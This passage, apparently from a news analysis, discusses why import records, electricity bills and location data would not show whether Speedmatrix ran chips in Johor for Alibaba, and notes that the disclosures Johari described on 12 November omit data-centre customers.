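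It would probably not have settled the question about Speedmatrix. If the company did run chips in Johor for Alibaba, the import records, the electricity bill and the location data could all have been accurate. Officials would have needed the rental contract, the payments, the access logs or an employee willing to talk. The disclosures Johari described on 12 November cover a data centre's operator, location and GPUs, but not its customers.
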